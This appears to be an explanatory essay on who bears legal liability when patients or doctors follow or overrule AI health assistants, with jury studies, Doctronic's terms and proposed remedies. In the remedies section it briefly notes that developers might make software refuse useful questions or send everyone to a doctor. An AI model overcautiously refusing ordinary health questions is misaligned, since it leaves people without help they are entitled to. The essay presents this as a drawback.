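### The patient followed the assistant, and the doctor was right

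The woman's doctor told her to keep taking lisinopril because of her weak heart. Her AI assistant tells her to stop, she does, and a few weeks later she is in hospital with heart failure.

Her main claim is against the company. She has to prove that the assistant was defective or the company negligent, and that she would have kept taking the tablet if the assistant had answered properly. Lanphear thinks causation may be the company's best defence. The company could point to her existing heart disease and to anything she left out of her question. It may also cite terms such as Doctronic's, which tell users of its free AI tool not to rely on the tool against their physician's advice. O'Connor expects courts to put little blame on patients who trusted a tool presented as authoritative.

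If the patient's clinic supplied the assistant, she could also sue the clinic for choosing or supervising it badly. The doctor would normally have a good defence, having given sound advice. But if the patient had told the doctor what the assistant recommended and the doctor said nothing, that silence could be malpractice. O'Connor advises doctors to correct the mistake and record the correction.

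It is less clear whether the doctor should have asked. Etkin and Joralemon argue that reasonable care may come to include asking patients whether a chatbot has advised them about their medicines. Clinicians already have to list everything a patient takes, but that list may not show that she stopped a tablet on AI advice. They cite a survey of nearly 1,700 US physicians in which 29% said no patient had ever disclosed using AI. Doctors who wait to be told will therefore probably miss many cases.

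### The patient followed the doctor, and the assistant was right

The man's assistant advises him to hold the ibuprofen. He trusts his surgeon more, takes it and bleeds.

The patient would sue the surgeon and probably the hospital. He would have to prove that a reasonably careful surgeon would have checked his medicines before recommending ibuprofen, and that the ibuprofen caused the bleeding. The assistant's warning suggests that anyone who looked at the patient's medication list could have spotted the danger, but it doesn't prove that the surgeon was careless.

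The hospital might reply that the patient ignored a clear warning, and many American states reduce a patient's damages by his share of the fault. He has a good answer, because he followed his doctor's advice, as assistants routinely tell users to do. He has little reason to sue the company unless the warning was badly designed, for example placed at the end of a full dosing schedule.

The hardest question is what the hospital knew. If the assistant sent its warning to the clinic on Friday evening and nobody opened the message until Monday, a court would have to decide whether receiving it made the hospital responsible for acting on it. A hospital that invites such messages but has nobody to read them at weekends would have a weak defence.

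### The doctor overruled a correct warning

Now suppose an on-call doctor reads the warning on Saturday morning and tells the man to take the ibuprofen anyway. If this harms him, he could sue the doctor and the hospital. The doctor can't claim not to have known about the apixaban, so the dispute would be about whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same choice. A note such as "two days only, no history of ulcers" would help the defence, but dismissing the warning without giving a reason would make it much weaker.

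The company did what it should have done, though the doctor might argue that the software raised too many false alarms for anyone to take each one seriously. Courts haven't settled how much weight a correct AI warning carries as evidence of what a careful doctor would do. Etkin and Joralemon cite legal scholars who think that, as AI tools improve, failing to consult an available tool could itself become malpractice.

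### The doctor approved wrong AI advice

Under prior review, an assistant might draft a message telling the woman with the weak heart to stop lisinopril, and her doctor might approve it without noticing the mistake. The doctor is the obvious defendant, because the doctor authorized the advice. The hospital may be liable as the employer, or because it gave its doctors more drafts than they could check. The company may argue that it only advised a clinician and that its warnings to the clinic were adequate. The learned intermediary rule concerns warnings, so the patient could still claim that the software's design was defective. Etkin and Joralemon note that scholars have questioned whether a doctor can be a meaningful intermediary when the software's reasoning is opaque.

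The patient has to prove that a reasonably careful doctor would have caught the error. That may be hard, since roughly two-thirds of the physicians in the simulated inbox missed each planted error, and the doctor's lawyer could argue that missing it was normal. A court might still find a common mistake careless, especially when the patient's heart disease is on the same screen. If the court accepts the doctor's argument and the patient can't prove a defect in the software either, nobody pays, even though a doctor was supposed to check the message.

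### How jurors judge doctors who use AI

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested the last two situations with people who could serve on juries. They recruited about 2,000 US adults and analysed answers from the 1,356 who remained after exclusions. Each participant read about a patient with ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times as much, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision, with higher ratings meaning a lower risk of liability.

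Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024. Their analysis included 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The physicians stood in for the experts German courts appoint.

| AI's advice and the doctor's response | Dose the patient got | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, accepted | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
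| Nonstandard, accepted | Nonstandard | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard, rejected | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard, rejected | Nonstandard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The published article gives the physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, which must be a misprint.)

When a doctor gave the standard dose, participants in 2020 rated the doctor 5.77 if the AI had agreed and 4.55 if it had recommended something else, a difference of 1.22 points. In 2023, the difference among US adults was only 0.42. People may have become less impressed by AI, but differences between the two samples could also explain the change.

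The doctor who rejected standard advice went against both the AI and normal practice, and did worst in every group. A doctor who tells a man on apixaban to take ibuprofen despite a correct warning is in much the same position. A doctor who approves a wrong draft that looks like ordinary care is closer to the top row. So a doctor who worries about lawsuits has a reason to accept the software's advice, on top of any automation bias.

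Bernstein and colleagues found something similar when they asked members of the public to judge a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. They assigned participants to five conditions, four of which included AI, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). When the radiologist missed a brain bleed and AI wasn't mentioned, just over 56% sided with the patient. When the AI had missed the bleed too, half did. Participants judged the radiologist more harshly when the AI had found the abnormality. Telling them how often the AI was wrong also affected their judgement, which suggests that a doctor could defend overruling a warning by showing that the software often raises false alarms.

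How the doctor works with the AI can also affect whom jurors blame. In the team's follow-up study (dated 10 March in Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*), the radiologist again missed a bleed that the AI had flagged, and a clot-dissolving drug then made the bleeding worse. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that mock jurors sided with the patient less often if the radiologist had read the scan twice instead of once. The radiologist missed the bleed in both versions, so jurors seem to give credit for visible care. Clinics may therefore adopt a second reading for legal protection, whether or not it catches more errors.

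### How far the experiments apply to patient-facing assistants

In all of these experiments, the AI advised a doctor and the patient never saw its recommendation. The results are therefore most useful for prior review, where the doctor also receives the AI's advice and decides what to do with it. They provide little evidence about how jurors would judge a patient who had to choose between her doctor's advice and the AI's. Jurors might blame her for disobeying her doctor, or feel more sympathy because the AI's advice sounded confident and misled her.

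People in the experiments also judged only the doctor, whereas a real patient could sue the company as well. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants lowered their ratings of the human user's part in the harm when the researchers added a developer to the chain of events, but hardly changed their view of the AI. If jurors treated doctors like those users, naming the company as a defendant would take some of the blame off the doctor.

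Real trials also include days of expert testimony, and many malpractice cases settle before a jury hears them. Tobia and colleagues point out that the likely verdict still influences settlements. But their experiment and the later repetition both used a single cancer case, which is very different from a patient asking about a cough on a phone.

Survey respondents also tend to hold the clinician responsible. In a survey of 500 people reported in *Patient Perspectives on AI for Mental Health Care*, more than 80% said that a mental health professional who made an error while using AI would be responsible for it. They were much more divided on who should make sure that the AI is safe, with 45.8% choosing the company that made the program, followed by 27% choosing the professional. Physicians more often hold developers and institutions liable, according to research summarised in *From Assistance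 to Autonomy*.

### Doctronic's terms

Contract terms can decide whether any of these claims is worth bringing. When Doctronic began renewing prescriptions in Utah, it asserted in its terms that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and denied that its services created a doctor–patient relationship. It also capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater, so a patient hospitalised by a bad renewal could have won a claim and still recovered less than the cost of the ambulance.

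In its memorandum of 6 May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed that Doctronic delete the malpractice waiver without replacing it and stop applying the cap to claims about renewals. The office reasoned that Doctronic was in effect exercising the clinical judgement for which doctors can be sued. The office did not order these changes, but Doctronic made most of them. In late November, its *Terms of Service* did not contain the waiver.

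| Issue | Free AI tool | Utah renewals |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship with a doctor | None | With a named physician |
| Cap on the company's liability | $200 or six months of fees, whichever is greater | The limits of the company's or its medical practice's insurance |
| Disclaimer that the tool gives no medical advice | Applies | Doesn't apply |
| Disputes | Usually arbitration | Usually arbitration |

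Doctronic replaced the cap on renewals instead of removing it, and the clause doesn't specify the insurance amount. Patients can opt out of arbitration by writing to the company within 30 days of registering or agreeing to the terms, but few are likely to do so before anything has gone wrong.

Under these terms, the amount the woman with the cough can recover could, oddly, depend on which software she used. If she mentions the cough while renewing her lisinopril and the software wrongly issues the renewal, her claim could be worth as much as the insurance covers. But if she asks the free tool about it and gets equally bad advice, the company's terms limit her to $200.

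The terms also state that each renewal is the practice of medicine by the named physician, "whether or not that physician reviews an individual renewal". In the pilot's last phase, when physicians check only a sample, at least nine in ten renewals will carry the name of a physician who may never have seen them.

### Accountability without control

Many patients want a named doctor to be responsible. In focus groups for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, patients insisted that an identifiable person be accountable, and one said, "There has to be a physician behind it." A named doctor can explain the decision to the patient, can lose their licence, and has insurance to pay a claim. If responsibility were divided among a doctor, a clinic, a software company and the supplier of its model, each could blame the others until the patient gave up.

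*The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) argues that AI creates no special gap in responsibility. Designers are responsible for the design, doctors and institutions for using the system, and the treating physician for acting on its output. Medicine has always involved uncertainty. A patient may react badly to a drug in a way that nobody could have predicted, but we still consider someone responsible for prescribing it.

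Physicians in the prostate cancer study, however, complained that they have to answer for systems whose design and workings they don't control. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, calls this a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human can absorb the blame for an accident they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the company behind it. *Data over dialogue* (2025) cites the related idea of a responsibility gap, which arises when nobody has enough control over a machine's actions to take responsibility for them.

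The comparison with drug reactions works for a doctor who has the record open and time to consider a single recommendation, but less well for someone approving the fortieth draft of the day in a queue that management designed. California's AB 3030 makes this worse by letting clinics omit the AI notice from messages that a clinician has reviewed, so an injured patient may not know there is an AI company that could be held responsible.

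It seems fairest to hold clinicians accountable for what they could have changed. A doctor who sets a maximum insulin dose in UpDoc should answer for that number, but not for a language model that mistakes 66 for 166. The physicians named on Doctronic's protocol can reasonably answer for it, but blaming them is much harder to justify if the software misreads a label on a renewal they never saw. Respondents to *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, a pilot survey, raised a similar point, and one thought it unfair to praise or blame a clinician for the results of a system that acts completely independently.

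### Proposed remedies

Putting more liability on developers would move the cost to the people who can fix the software for every patient at once, and give them a reason to measure errors before launch. But they might respond by making the software refuse useful questions or tell everyone to see a doctor, which is little help to someone who can't get an appointment.

Insurance is a more modest change. Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind AI malpractice policy, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. The policy makes it more likely that an injured patient will be compensated, but liability insurance normally pays only when the insured party is liable. Michelle Mello notes in the same article that courts haven't settled whether the company behind the AI has the same responsibility as a prescribing doctor. An insurer could still help by requiring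 error rates before setting a price.

Shared liability would divide the cost of compensating a patient among several parties. *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation* proposes separate duties for clinicians, the institutions that introduce AI and developers, depending on how much human oversight a tool needs and how risky it is. This could be fair to doctors but force the patient to sue three parties instead of one. One solution is to let the patient recover the full amount from the clinic, which would then have to claim the developer's share from the developer. Hospitals can partly arrange this in their contracts with suppliers, and McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* advises them to review those contracts and their malpractice insurance.

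A no-fault scheme would pay the patient without deciding who was careless. New Zealand already compensates many injuries from medical treatment this way. The man with the bleeding stomach would still have to show that the ibuprofen caused the bleeding, but he wouldn't have to show that the surgeon, the hospital or the company was to blame. Somebody would have to fund the scheme, and a company that paid the same contribution regardless of its safety record would have less reason to improve it.

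All of these remedies except a pure no-fault scheme depend on knowing what each party knew and when. A log could record it. In this invented example, the man waits for an answer before taking the tablet:

| Time | Event | Why it matters later |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, 18:40 | Assistant warns the patient about ibuprofen with apixaban | The company can show that it warned him |
| Friday, 18:41 | Assistant sends the warning to the clinic | The hospital can't deny receiving it |
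| Saturday, 09:15 | On-call doctor opens it and writes "two days only, no history of ulcers" | The doctor knew of the danger but had a reason |
| Saturday, 09:30 | Patient reads the doctor's reply and takes the first tablet | He relied on the doctor's decision |

Without the third line, the doctor and the hospital could each blame the other. The log should also keep the model version and the parts of the patient's record it used, because the company may have replaced the model by the time anyone sues. The patient needs a right to a copy, since the clinic and the company may both have reasons not to produce one.

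Logs could also make doctors more defensive. Doctors may find it safer to click "accept" if they know that every rejected warning will be on file and have heard how jurors treat doctors who overrule AI. Recording how long the draft was open and how many other drafts were waiting would help a court see whether the doctor had a real chance to check it and whether the hospital had given the doctor enough time.
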